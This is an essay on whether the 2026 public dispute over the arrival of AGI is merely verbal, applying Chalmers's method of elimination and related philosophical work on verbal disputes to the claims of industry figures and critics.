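# Is the dispute over whether AGI has arrived merely verbal?

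## The 2026 dispute over whether AGI has arrived

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for a machine that matches human intelligence across a wide range of tasks, unlike a chess program, which masters only one. Nobody has settled how wide the range has to be or which humans set the standard. That hardly mattered until 2026, because every earlier system fell far short. Then a group of academics, and later senior executives at OpenAI (the company behind ChatGPT) and Nvidia (which makes most of the chips that AI runs on), said that AGI already existed or was just arriving. Other experts denied it, often after seeing the same test results.

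### Claims and denials

The first claim in the dispute was also the most carefully argued, and it came from a university. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), a comment published in *Nature* in February, answers yes for large language models (LLMs), the programs behind ChatGPT and its rivals. Eddy Keming Chen is a philosopher of science, Mikhail Belkin is a data scientist, Leon Bergen is a linguist and computer scientist, and David Danks works on data science, philosophy and policy. They write that, by reasonable standards, "we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent" (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*).

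Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes how the four sorted the evidence into three tiers. The lowest tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold medals at academic olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary discoveries, which few humans make. They held that the best current models had reached the first two tiers. "Insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too," Chen said. They admitted that general intelligence has no clear threshold, and they judged the machines by their behaviour, as people judge one another.

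Philosophers objected to several steps of this argument, and two of the objections concern the term "AGI". Daniel Story, commenting at Daily Nous, pointed out that the four define AGI by what humans can do and then dismiss a demand for bodily skills as human-centred bias. P. D. Magnus, in *Turing cycles* (2026), wrote that his bigger problem was with their question, and complained that they slip from talking about general intelligence to talking about AGI.

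The argument reached a much larger public on 3 September, when OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra. The company's launch posts listed test results but did not use the term "AGI", according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). Its president, Greg Brockman, did use it. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that he told journalists it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and that people looking back would probably date the creation of AGI to about this time and perhaps to this model. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he said "we're into the AGI era now", but allowed that the model to cross most people's threshold might be Astra, the one before it or the one after. He added that OpenAI had once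 expected a single moment that everybody would recognise, but AGI had turned into "this blurry thing".

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived," but did not define the term. In the same post, he credited more than 100,000 Nvidia chips with Astra's training and promised 400,000 more. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, counted the post as his third such declaration. In March, he had made one on Lex Fridman's podcast, where he defined AGI as the ability to create a company worth $1 billion (Fortune, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, 2026). Between March and September, on an earnings call for the quarter ending in August, he described the AGI milestone as senseless, as TechSpot noted. It is hard to find one settled meaning of "AGI" in these remarks.

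Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of the industry's claims, replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". He also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to say such things. Huang did, since Nvidia sells the chips and had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February. That is a reason to discount his testimony, but it leaves open whether he was right. Analysts at the research firm Forrester wrote in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* that Huang's post sounded more like marketing than measurement, but they agreed with him. They also complained that Marcus had helped to write one definition of AGI and had then moved to a list of ten feats from a bet of his, several of which looked to them more like superintelligence, meaning ability well beyond the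 human level.

The organisation with perhaps the best claim to neutrality was the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark that Brockman boasted about. Its staff tested Astra themselves and reported record scores. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation called the result a major milestone but added, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would "be amazed if it really has matched all human cognitive capabilities". He offered to eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. In the same article, Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney denied the claim for a different reason. She thought the term had no definition stable enough to judge Astra against. Her objection is to the word, so it would stand whatever Astra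 could do.

The dispute continued in the autumn. Ethan Mollick, who writes the widely read AI newsletter One Useful Thing, tried out a newer model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. Unlike Huang, he began by defining AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that one can do on a computer. By that measure he called the model "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI", because it still fell well behind people in some areas.

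In November the dispute moved from AGI to superintelligence. On 20 November an Anthropic researcher, Levent Alpöge, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century conjecture about prime numbers. Two days later Elon Musk wrote on X that superintelligence had arrived. He named no model and gave no specific evidence in the post, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026). Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, answered that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions, a skill most 17-year-olds learn in about twenty hours of practice. He called this "a rather strange kind of superintelligence" in a post reproduced in NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026). LeCun did not contest the proof in that post, but he differed over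 what a superintelligence should be able to do.

### Where the term came from

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and military security, but it caught on only some years later, among researchers who thought their field had become too timid. Programs such as Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, excelled at one task and could do nothing else. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that people adopted "AGI" to return to the field's original goal of broadly capable machines. Ben Goertzel, who did much to spread the term, remembers that anyone who spoke of building real thinking machines in the 1990s was considered "a nutcase". But Joanna Bryson, who was doing AI research at the time,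 regards the term as a pejorative, since it implied that everyone outside the AGI camp was wasting their time on small problems.

The term "AGI" began as the opposite of "narrow" AI, with little indication of how intelligent a system had to be. Companies such as OpenAI took it up in the 2010s and added to its meaning, using it at first for machines meant to rival and then surpass human intelligence. It later became, in a phrase that the AI Now Institute quotes, "central to their marketing efforts". Mitchell recounts that when robots kept struggling with laundry and doorknobs, common definitions of AGI dropped physical tasks, and the standard became what a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. Mollick's definition fits this later standard, while LeCun's examples of the teenage driver and the eight-year-old fit the older one.

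Someone who uses "AGI" in its oldest sense can reasonably say that it arrived some time ago. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in 2023, in Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, that it had arrived. They compared that year's language models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer, which was general despite being slow and unreliable next to its successors. Agüera y Arcas repeated the point to Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a *Scientific American* article of September 2026. He argued that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the early language models were barely articulate but general, so generality and level of ability are separate dimensions. Joscha Bach, another of the term's pioneers, told Musser that today's systems do not deserve the "G". In his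 view, a truly intelligent machine would not need to read the whole internet first.

The AGI Society, a research organization, reviewed the September claims in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) and stated that no generally accepted empirical test exists, which is unsurprising when the term's meaning is so unsettled. Its staff listed candidate tests instead. To pass Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, a machine must be mistaken for a person in written conversation. To pass the coffee test, which people often credit to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, it must walk into a stranger's house and make a pot of coffee. Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed ten tasks and counted success at eight of them as strong evidence. A machine can do well on one of these tests and fail another. In a study from March 2025, judges took the model GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of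 the time, more often than they took the actual humans for human, but the model could not physically make a pot of coffee.

### Models, harnesses and benchmarks

Much of the argument depends on how the systems work. A large language model is a program that predicts text. Its developer trains it on an enormous body of writing, adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. Further training rewards useful answers. After that, the weights normally stay fixed, even during long conversations with users.

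In a conversation, the model can use only what training stored in its weights and the text it currently has. The context window limits how much text that can be. When a long task exceeds the window, some earlier material has to be dropped or summarized.

An agent is a model that can act as well as answer. The model proposes a step, such as clicking a button or running a piece of code, and software called the harness carries it out and returns the result. This repeats until the task is finished or the attempt fails. The harness also stores any notes or other records the agent keeps between steps, so a good harness can partly make up for a short context window and fixed weights.

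A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark at the centre of the September argument, consists of small turn-based games without instructions. Players have to work out by trial what the controls do and what counts as winning. ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public, and humans can solve all of them. ARC Prize scores how many actions a player needs as well as whether the player finishes, because it wants to measure how quickly a newcomer learns.

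Astra's scores depended heavily on the harness, even though the model's weights stayed the same. Its best score was 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. Its best was 99.9% with a second harness, which uses OpenAI's features for preserving the model's hidden reasoning and condensing long sessions. These two scores came from different reasoning settings, but at the highest setting the gap was similar, with 62.7% on the Standard harness and 98.6% on the second. With the second harness, Astra also needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize's staff admitted that they had expected people to stay ahead of machines in this kind of efficiency.

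ARC Prize stands by both scores, since one compares models on equal terms and the other measures how well a model does with the tools its maker built for it. But its staff add that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions. They also point out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike the real world. Brockman told Stratechery that he considers it a detail whether a system's memory is in its weights or in a written scratchpad. He and ARC Prize could agree on every number in the results and still give different answers to whether Astra is AGI.

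### The squirrel

The American philosopher William James described an argument much like this one in the second lecture of *Pragmatism* (1907). On a camping trip, he returned from a walk to find his companions arguing about a squirrel. They imagined it clinging to one side of a tree trunk while a man stands on the other side. The man runs round the tree to see the squirrel, but it moves round the trunk just as fast, so the tree always blocks his view. The man certainly goes round the tree, but the campers were evenly split over whether he also goes round the squirrel, and each side wanted James's vote.

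James told them that the answer depends on what "going round" means. If it means being to the north of the squirrel, then east, south, west and north again, the man does go round it. If it means being in front of the squirrel, then to its right, behind it, to its left and in front again, he does not, because the squirrel keeps its belly towards him the whole time. Once the campers draw this distinction they have nothing left to argue about, since they never disagreed about where the man ran or which way the squirrel faced. James adds that one or two of the more heated campers called this a dodge and insisted that they meant "round" in plain English, but most of the others thought he had settled it.

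Philosophers call a dispute verbal when the parties seem to disagree about the world but their disagreement comes entirely from meaning different things by a word. Some of the AGI dispute fits this description well. If by "AGI" Agüera y Arcas means "not confined to one task" and Walsh means "equal to people in every cognitive ability", they can both be right about Astra.

Other parts of the dispute fit the comparison with the campers badly. Walsh's offer to eat his hat rests on a prediction that anyone with access to Astra and an eight-year-old can test. When LeCun brought up self-driving cars, someone replied on X that superhuman ones were already carrying paying passengers, so the two were at least partly disputing what cars can do. The campers also had nothing at stake in their answer, whereas investors have put trillions of dollars into the pursuit of AGI, and Mitchell warns that governments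 now refer to the term in strategies and policies whose application could change with the definition. People may therefore have reasons to argue over the word's meaning even when they agree about what the machines can do.

David Chalmers, a philosopher who has written on verbal disputes, proposes banning the contested word and seeing whether the parties can still state something they disagree about. James's campers, who argued over whether a man had gone round a squirrel, could not have done so. The people arguing over AGI may be in the same position, or they may have several disagreements, obscured by one vague word, about what these systems can do and what will follow from it.

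## How to tell a verbal dispute from a substantive one

Banning the word "AGI" from a dispute proves little unless we know how to interpret what happens next. If two people keep arguing without the word, they may have found their real disagreement, or they may have changed the subject. If they stop arguing, they may never have disagreed, or they may lack other words to express their disagreement. Chalmers has a theory that deals with most of these possibilities, though other philosophers have found faults in it.

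### What makes a dispute verbal

In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), Chalmers takes the simplest case, in which one person asserts a sentence S and another rejects it. He counts their dispute as verbal if they disagree about the meaning of some expression T in S and their dispute over S arises wholly because of that disagreement. For James's campers, S was "The man goes round the squirrel" and T was "go round".

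"In virtue of" has to mean more than "as a result of". Two colleagues might fall out over a word and then, out of spite, contradict each other about budgets and the weather. The word caused those later disputes, but it does not explain what they are about, so they are not verbal. Chalmers's rough check is to ask whether reasonable parties who came to agree on the meaning of T would then agree about S. In his slides, *Verbal Disputes and Philosophical Progress*, he notes that people who agree on the meaning of "planet" will agree on whether Pluto is one, but people who agree on the meaning of "killed" can still disagree on whether Oswald killed Kennedy. The check can fail if, for instance, settling the meaning of one word makes people so cooperative that they give way on everything else.

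On this account, a word's meaning is more than the set of things it applies to. Two people who disagree about whether O. J. Simpson was a murderer disagree about whom "murderer" applies to, but they can mean exactly the same thing by it. Likewise, a person who says that Astra is AGI and a person who denies it must disagree about what "AGI" applies to, but that alone does not make their dispute verbal.

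Whether a dispute is verbal also depends on who is arguing and what they already agree on. James's campers had a verbal dispute over "the man goes round the squirrel" because they agreed about how the man and the squirrel had moved. If they had agreed that he went round some animal, but not on whether it was a squirrel or a mouse, their dispute over the same sentence would have been factual. Chalmers therefore doesn't call any question verbal in itself. So there may be no single answer to whether the AGI dispute is verbal, and we have to ask separately about Marcus and Huang and about LeCun and Musk.

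Chalmers thinks that two simpler definitions of a verbal dispute leave out too much. On one, a dispute is verbal if the parties' definitions turn the disputed sentence into two different sentences, and they agree on which of the two are true. This covers many verbal disputes, but people often have no definition to offer, and it misses those cases. In *Moby-Dick*, Ishmael insists that the whale is a fish, while granting that it has lungs and warm blood, which other fish lack. He and the naturalist Linnaeus could agree about every feature of the animal and still disagree over whether to call it a "fish", even if neither could define the word. The same could easily happen with "AGI", which Huang declared to have arrived in September without saying what it was.

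The other definition uses propositions, the claims that sentences express. It counts a dispute over S as verbal if the parties use S to express two different propositions and agree about the truth of both. Chalmers's counterexample is the deferential squirrel case. Suppose that both campers intend "go round" to mean whatever English speakers generally mean by it, and that English speakers use it in only one of James's two senses. Then both campers use the phrase in that sense, even though one of them is mistaken about what it is. One asserts the proposition that the other denies, so the definition does not count their dispute as verbal. But the argument is as pointless as the original, and clarifying the phrase ends it in the same way.

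*Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* (Cohnitz 2020) borrows a more lifelike case from the philosopher Brendan Balcerak Jackson. An American says that more than seven billion people live on earth. Guido, a German speaker, objects that there are far fewer. He intends to speak ordinary American English, but he thinks that "billion" means the same as the German *Billion*, a million million. His sentence contradicts the American's, but the two do not disagree about the size of the world's population.

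Chalmers calls such disputes broadly verbal and keeps "narrowly verbal" for those in which the parties express different propositions, though he does not mind if others use "verbal dispute" only for the narrow kind. In both kinds, the answer seems not to matter. But a pointless dispute need not be verbal, since people could argue pointlessly about whether the first 10^100 digits of pi contain an odd or an even number of odd digits. Nor are all verbal disputes pointless, because the meaning of a word can matter in a law or a contract. Chalmers therefore calls a dispute merely verbal only if how people use the word makes no important difference to the matter in hand.

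### The method of elimination

One could try to resolve a verbal dispute by asking both parties what they mean, but people are bad at saying what they mean. Chalmers's method of elimination avoids the question. It has three steps:

1. Ban the suspect expression T, together with any undisputed synonyms.
2. Look for a new sentence, S', which does not contain T, such that the parties disagree about S' non-verbally and their dispute over S' is part of the dispute over S.
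3. If there is such a sentence, the original dispute was not wholly verbal, or at least there is a substantive dispute nearby. If there is none, it was wholly verbal, with one exception.

Two people who argue about whether Simpson was a murderer can continue without the word "murderer" by arguing about whether he slashed his ex-wife's neck with a knife. Two people who argue about whether Pluto is a planet, but agree about its size and orbit, will find it much harder to say what they disagree about without the word "planet".

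The method requires S' to be part of the original dispute because any two people disagree about something, so it would otherwise succeed too easily. Marcus and Huang could ban "AGI" and argue about the proper price of Nvidia's shares, but that would not show whether their earlier dispute was verbal. On Chalmers's counterfactual test, the dispute over S' is part of the dispute over S if (i) agreeing that S' is true would lead the parties, if reasonable, to agree that S is true, and (ii) agreeing that S' is false would lead them to agree that S is false. A question whose answer would change a party's verdict in this way is often called a crux.

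Some sentences pass this test for the wrong reason. Suppose two people both let the president of the astronomical society decide what "planet" means, and both know what each candidate for the job thinks about Pluto, but they disagree about who won the election. Who won is a factual question, and settling it would settle their argument about Pluto, but only by telling them how to use the word "planet". Chalmers excludes such cases, in which S' bears on S through a disagreement about language.

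The test can also mistake a verbal dispute for a substantive one. Suppose Jo says a new model is AGI, meaning that it is not confined to one kind of task, and Mo says it is not, meaning that it does not match people at everything. Each agrees with what the other means, so the dispute is wholly verbal. But they also disagree about whether the model had seen the answers to a famous benchmark. Jo thinks it had not, but would stop believing that the model is general if shown otherwise. Mo thinks it had, but would concede that the model matches people at everything if shown otherwise. Settling this question would lead them to agree about whether the model is AGI, whatever the answer, so the test would classify their dispute as substantive. Chalmers, who describes this possibility in the abstract, thinks it does little harm in practice. It requires an unusual disagreement about how much the evidence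 shows, and the parties do end up arguing about something real.

Often the new sentence contains another suspect word. Two people who give up "AGI" may argue instead about whether a model can "learn" or whether it performs at a "human" level, and they may mean different things by those words too. They then need to repeat the procedure with the new word. A party who says "our disagreement is about what 'AGI' means" has not passed the test, because the ban covers mentioning the word as well as using it.

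The exception is what Chalmers calls vocabulary exhaustion. Imagine a language whose only moral word is "good". If that word is banned, its speakers can no longer state their moral disagreements, but they can clearly still have them. Chalmers thinks that in a language as rich as English this happens only with bedrock concepts, which are so basic that no other words can restate a dispute about them. His candidates include the moral "ought" and consciousness. The exception doesn't apply to most words. If two people agree on everything they can say about an object without using the word "car", but still disagree about whether it is a car, they are arguing about the word. "AGI" looks much more like "car" than like "ought", since the people who use it keep explaining it in other terms.

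The idea behind the method is older than Chalmers's article. He had applied it to a debate about physicalism, roughly the view that everything is physical, at a conference in 2005. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, described his own version in a 2008 blog post, *Taboo Your Words*, named after the party game in which players describe a word without saying it. In his example, Albert says that a tree falling in a deserted forest makes a sound, and Barry says that it doesn't. When they can no longer use the word "sound", Albert says that the tree causes acoustic vibrations and Barry says that it causes no auditory experiences, and these claims don't conflict.

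Yudkowsky's version of the test is stricter than Chalmers's in one respect. He wants people to describe what they expect to observe and the mechanisms inside things, and he warns against inventing a new word to replace the old one. This works well for disputes about what a machine will do, but it would leave much less room for moral disagreements between people who expect the same events. Chalmers considers those disagreements substantive.

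### Free will and the subscript gambit

Chalmers thinks questions of the form "What is X?" are especially likely to produce verbal disputes, and he has a special version of the method for them, called the subscript gambit. When two parties give different accounts of X, they stop using the term "X" and introduce two new terms, X1 and X2, one for each account. The question is then whether they still disagree non-verbally about anything involving X1 or X2, and whether settling that disagreement would help to settle the original dispute.

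His main example is free will. Determinism is the view that earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens, including every choice. Compatibilists hold that people could have free will even if determinism were true, and incompatibilists deny this. Suppose the compatibilist says freedom is the ability to do what one wants (freedom1), and the incompatibilist says it is the ability to be the ultimate origin of one's choices (freedom2). Both can probably agree that determinism leaves room for freedom1 but not for freedom2.

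They may still disagree about what freedom1 and freedom2 are good for. One might hold that nobody is morally responsible for an action without freedom2, and the other might think that freedom1 is enough. That dispute concerns praise and punishment and is not obviously verbal, though one could ban the term "moral responsibility" and check again. Or they may agree that freedom1 supports a weaker kind of responsibility, that freedom2 would support a stronger kind that could justify retribution, and that both are worth having, freedom2 more so. In that case they disagree about little more than which deserves the name.

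Whether the free will debate is verbal seems to depend on who is disagreeing. Chalmers suggests that P. F. Strawson and his son Galen disagree substantively about moral responsibility, whereas J. J. C. Smart and Derk Pereboom may agree about responsibility and differ only over what "free will" means.

One party may object that the gambit misses the real question. Both sides agree about everything that freedom1 and freedom2 involve, but which of them *is* freedom? Chalmers replies that it is hard to see what question remains, unless it is about how the community uses the word, which linguists can investigate, or about the speaker's own concept, which psychologists can. Neither answer would tell anyone more about free will. He adds that an answer could still be worth money if someone offered a prize that pays out only if the man goes round the squirrel, but the judges could award it by finding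 out how people use "go round". A dispute about the position of a single particle would usually be just as pointless. But if the path of an asteroid heading for the earth depended on that particle, no study of usage would settle where the asteroid was going.

Chalmers thinks that someone who already knows everything about Pluto's orbit and the uses of "planet" would learn almost nothing more by learning whether Pluto is a planet. He calls it a kind of fetishism to value that extra true belief for its own sake, though he admits that he cannot prove such values mistaken. He seems right about Pluto, but less clearly right about words that guide how people treat one another. Chalmers himself thinks that what such words ought to mean can be a serious question.

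### When the parties mean different things

Many disputes are partly verbal and partly substantive. Suppose that A says "AGI has arrived" and means p, that some existing system is not confined to one kind of task. B denies the sentence but takes it to mean q, that some existing system matches people in every kind of mental work. Given what they said, A accepts p and B rejects q. Whether they disagree about more than the meaning of "AGI" depends on what B thinks of p and what A thinks of q. The table shows the possible combinations and what would happen if both parties adopted the same meaning.

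| B's view of p | A's view of q | If both mean p | If both mean q | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| accepts | rejects | both say yes | both say no | wholly verbal |
| rejects | rejects | they still disagree | both say no | partly verbal |
| accepts | accepts | both say yes | they still disagree | partly verbal |
| rejects | accepts | they still disagree | they still disagree | partly verbal |

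If A and B mean the same thing from the start, so that p and q are one proposition, the dispute is substantive.

Chalmers calls a dispute partly verbal if it arises partly from a disagreement about meaning and partly from a substantive one. The last three rows all qualify, because the parties mean different things by "AGI" and also disagree about p, q or both. But the choice of meaning matters much less in the last row than in the others. Where B accepts p and A accepts q, they would agree if they used "AGI" in A's sense and disagree if they used it in B's. An outsider could mistake this for a purely verbal dispute or a purely factual one, depending on which definition came up first. Where they disagree about both p and q, they would disagree under either definition. Defining their terms would still help, but only by showing them that they have two disputes.

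A difference in meaning can also hide a disagreement. If two people both say that AGI has arrived but mean different things by it, they will think they agree, even if one of them thinks that what the other means is plainly false. Chalmers calls this verbal agreement. Yudkowsky imagined asking a group of futurists whether there would be artificial intelligence within thirty years, and guessed that at least half would say yes and congratulate one another on the consensus. If they then had to describe what they expected to see without using that term or words like "computers" and "think", he thought that one might find "quite a conflict of expectations". He reports no such survey, but the possibility is a reason to ban "AGI" in discussions among people who agree that it has arrived, as well as between them and their opponents.

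### Asking what the word is for

Chalmers concludes that philosophers should replace the question "What is X?" with the questions of which roles they want X to play and what can play them. A role might be explaining something or justifying a way of treating people. With belief, for example, one state of mind may explain how people act, and another may explain what they sincerely say. Once we know which state explains which, Chalmers thinks it matters little which of them is really belief. He expects most philosophical words to have several interesting concepts close to them, and says the same of the word "gene" in biology.

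A person who asks whether AGI has arrived may want to know whether a machine can take over their job, or whether it could run a laboratory without supervision. If a system can do one and not the other, the two answers would tell this person more than a yes or no to the original question. Chalmers admits that this advice does not abolish verbal disputes, because people have to describe the roles in words. He thinks that those words are usually less contested than the original one, and that where they are not, people can repeat the process in the hope of reaching common ground. That seems too hopeful for "do a person's job", which people could argue about for a long time, but it is easier to see how to investigate whether a machine can do a person's job than whether AGI has arrived.

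### Rival definitions

Eli Hirsch, who has argued that many disputes in metaphysics are verbal, proposes a different criterion based on charitable interpretation. As Chalmers paraphrases it, we imagine one community where everybody talks as A does and another where everybody talks as B does. The dispute is verbal if A and B, interpreting both languages correctly, would agree that each of them speaks the truth in their own language. This criterion gives the right result in the deferential squirrel case. In a community where everyone used "go round" as the mistaken camper does, the phrase would mean what he thinks it means, and he would be right.

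Chalmers objects that people can be mistaken about what their own words mean without deferring to anybody. Suppose Sue says something false that she believes to be true. One person says she did not lie. Another thinks any false statement is a lie and says she did, but would take this back after a little reflection. Their dispute is verbal because they agree about what Sue said and believed, and about how bad it was. But moving the second person to a community of like-minded speakers would not change the meaning of "lie", since those speakers would also withdraw the claim on reflection. Hirsch's test would therefore count the dispute as substantive. The test is still useful for "AGI", since one can imagine a country where everybody uses the word as Mollick does and ask whether Huang's claim would be true there.

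One weakness of Chalmers's definition is that it relies on beliefs about meaning. He suggests that speakers have such beliefs, perhaps tacitly, whenever they use a word. Cohnitz objects that young children use words competently before they can think about words. He adds that Guido, the German speaker, presumably believes, correctly, that "there are more than seven billion people" means that there are more than seven billion people, so his mistake must lie in how he is disposed to apply "billion". Chalmers partly anticipated this objection. His rough check is whether the parties would agree about S if they agreed about T. This check does not require every use of a word to involve a belief about it, and Cohnitz thinks it comes closer to the truth.

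Another problem arises when the parties know what the word means. Alexander Kocurek, in *Verbal Disagreement and Semantic Plans*, imagines two gods who know everything about Pluto and about how English speakers use "planet". One still insists on calling Pluto a planet and the other refuses. Their dispute doesn't arise from a disagreement about the word's actual meaning, because they have none. Kocurek concludes that verbal disagreements are fundamentally conflicts between plans for using words. Chalmers's slides define verbal disputes more broadly, and their definition covers the gods because it is enough that the parties use the term differently. But Kocurek is right that such people need not be confused or talking past each other. Each may be trying to get the other to adopt a usage, which philosophers call metalinguistic negotiation.

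Carrie Jenkins defines a merely verbal dispute without appealing to beliefs about meaning. On her definition, which Miller (2022) quotes in full in *Merely verbal disputes and common ground*, the parties sincerely engage in what looks like a dispute, they do not disagree over its subject matter, and they appear to disagree only because they use some relevant piece of language differently. The sincerity condition excludes cases such as two actors performing an argument.

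Miller objects that Jenkins does not say how to identify the subject matter of a dispute. In his example, friends in a pub are discussing American elections, and their conversation splits into two. Aidan says that Sanders won the election with 79.6% of the vote. Evan overhears this and insists the figure was 69.8%. Aidan means the Alaskan primary and Evan the Hawaiian one, and both have their figures right. We can call this dispute merely verbal only if we already know what each of them was talking about. Miller proposes to replace the subject matter with the common ground, a term that philosophers of language use for what everyone in a conversation accepts and believes the others accept. On his account, both claims in a merely verbal dispute are already part of the common ground, and the parties fail to notice this because of how they expressed them.

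That helps with the pub case, where both friends know the results, but it helps less where the parties have never established what they share. The September dispute over AGI took place largely in posts on X and remarks to journalists, and people who argue that way may not know what the others accept. Asking for the subject matter of "Has AGI arrived?" may also start another argument, since one person may say it is the abilities of a particular model and another may say it is the effect such models will have on the economy. Elimination has the advantage that nobody needs to say beforehand what the dispute is about, because its purpose is to find that out.

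In another of Jenkins's examples, two people argue about whether scepticism is mistaken, and they disagree only because they mean different things by "knowledge", a word neither of them uses. Chalmers's definition requires an expression T in the disputed sentence, so it could miss this case. The repeated bans would probably expose the problem, since it is difficult to say what scepticism is for long without mentioning knowledge, but only if one is willing to ban words that nobody has complained about. Similarly, two people can dispute whether a model does "what people do" without saying "AGI", while one has the average adult in mind and the other an expert.

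### What elimination may miss

In her doctoral thesis, *Words Matter*, Inga Vermeulen (2013) makes the most detailed criticism of the method itself, arguing that the counterfactual test is too strict. Suppose Hanna says John has no car, and Muriel, who confuses "car" with "cat", contradicts her because she knows he has a cat. Muriel also believes he has just bought a BMW, so the dispute is only partly verbal. Hanna now says John no longer has his Toyota. Muriel may agree, and once she has learned what "car" means, she may still reasonably maintain that John has a car, because of the BMW. Agreeing about the Toyota does not settle the dispute, although the question of the Toyota is plainly part of it.

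Vermeulen proposes dropping condition (i), which says that if the parties agree that S' is true, they must also agree that S is true. That is not quite enough, because condition (ii) can fail too. If S is "John has a car" and S' is "John has a Toyota", agreeing that S' is true settles S, but agreeing that S' is false does not, because he might have a BMW. Chalmers's slides avoid both problems by requiring only that resolving the dispute over S' at least partly resolve the dispute over S. This matters whenever people have several reasons for their verdict. For example, someone who denies that Astra is AGI because it cannot learn on the job and because it makes too many mistakes may concede one of these points and still deny that it is AGI.

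She also worries that the parties could pass the test with a sentence about the disputed word itself, such as "A 'beamer' is a kind of car", when one of them is a German speaker who thinks a beamer is a video projector. But Chalmers rules this out by banning mention of the word and excluding disputes that are linked through language. Speakers who defer to English usage pose a harder problem. Suppose they disagree about whether John bought a projector, but both know that he did not buy a BMW. Even if they came to agree that he bought a projector, they should not agree that he bought a "beamer", because in English the word means a BMW. The counterfactual test gives the wrong result here, and Vermeulen is not sure how to repair it. One could ask instead whether they would agree about what each speaker meant by the sentence. Banning "beamer" would still have led them to the question about the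 projector, so the fault seems to lie in the test rather than the method.

Vermeulen's main objection is that eliminating the disputed word does too little. She imagines two philosophers who dispute whether the victims of terrorism are always non-combatants. One defines terrorism as political violence against non-combatants, the other as violence meant to spread fear in a wider community for political purposes, and each agrees with what the other means. If they stop saying "terrorism", their own dispute ends, but the wider debate continues and other people will soon have the same argument. Vermeulen calls such disputes vital, because the parties still have to decide which distinctions the wider debate needs. She recommends the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's method of explication, which means deliberately revising a word's meaning to suit one's aims.

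She and Chalmers are closer than this suggests. He too thinks there are serious questions about what words ought to mean, and her thesis describes her proposal as sympathetic to his approach. They differ mainly over what eliminating a word achieves. Chalmers wants to find out what two people disagree about, and elimination can do that. But it cannot make a public debate clearer if the public keeps using the old word, which is likely with "AGI" given how much companies have invested in it.

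Cohnitz raises a deeper objection, about disputes that survive every ban. In an example he takes from Chalmers, humans and Martians look at two apples on a table. The humans say there are two objects, while the Martians also count the pair as an object and say there are three. They might settle this by speaking of two h-objects and three m-objects. But suppose the two species have different basic concepts of existence, and neither can acquire the other's. The humans will insist that m-objects do not really exist, the Martians will insist that they do, and no new vocabulary will help. By Chalmers's method, this would count as a substantive dispute about a bedrock concept. Cohnitz thinks they are still talking past each other, but that the difference between their concepts is too deep for them to notice. He calls this a deep conceptual disagreement.

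If Cohnitz is right, a dispute's failure to dissolve is weaker evidence that it is substantive than Chalmers supposes. Cohnitz complains that philosophers can too easily defend their disputes as substantive, because the disputes usually involve fundamental terms and philosophers can always claim to have reached bedrock. He concedes that his own tests cannot show which disputes are of this deep kind, and that independent evidence is needed. The worry seems slight for "AGI" itself, because LeCun and Agüera y Arcas can easily learn each other's definitions, even if they reject them. It would be more serious if, without the word "AGI", they ended up disagreeing about something like "understanding", where one side might suspect the other of lacking the concept.

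There may be no perfect set of rules for sorting these cases. *A Puzzle About Disputes and Disagreements* (2015) shows that four principles for telling genuine disagreements from merely verbal ones each look plausible but are incompatible. Chalmers presents his method as a way of using clear cases to judge unclear ones, not as a mechanical procedure, because it relies on recognising non-verbal disputes when they turn up.

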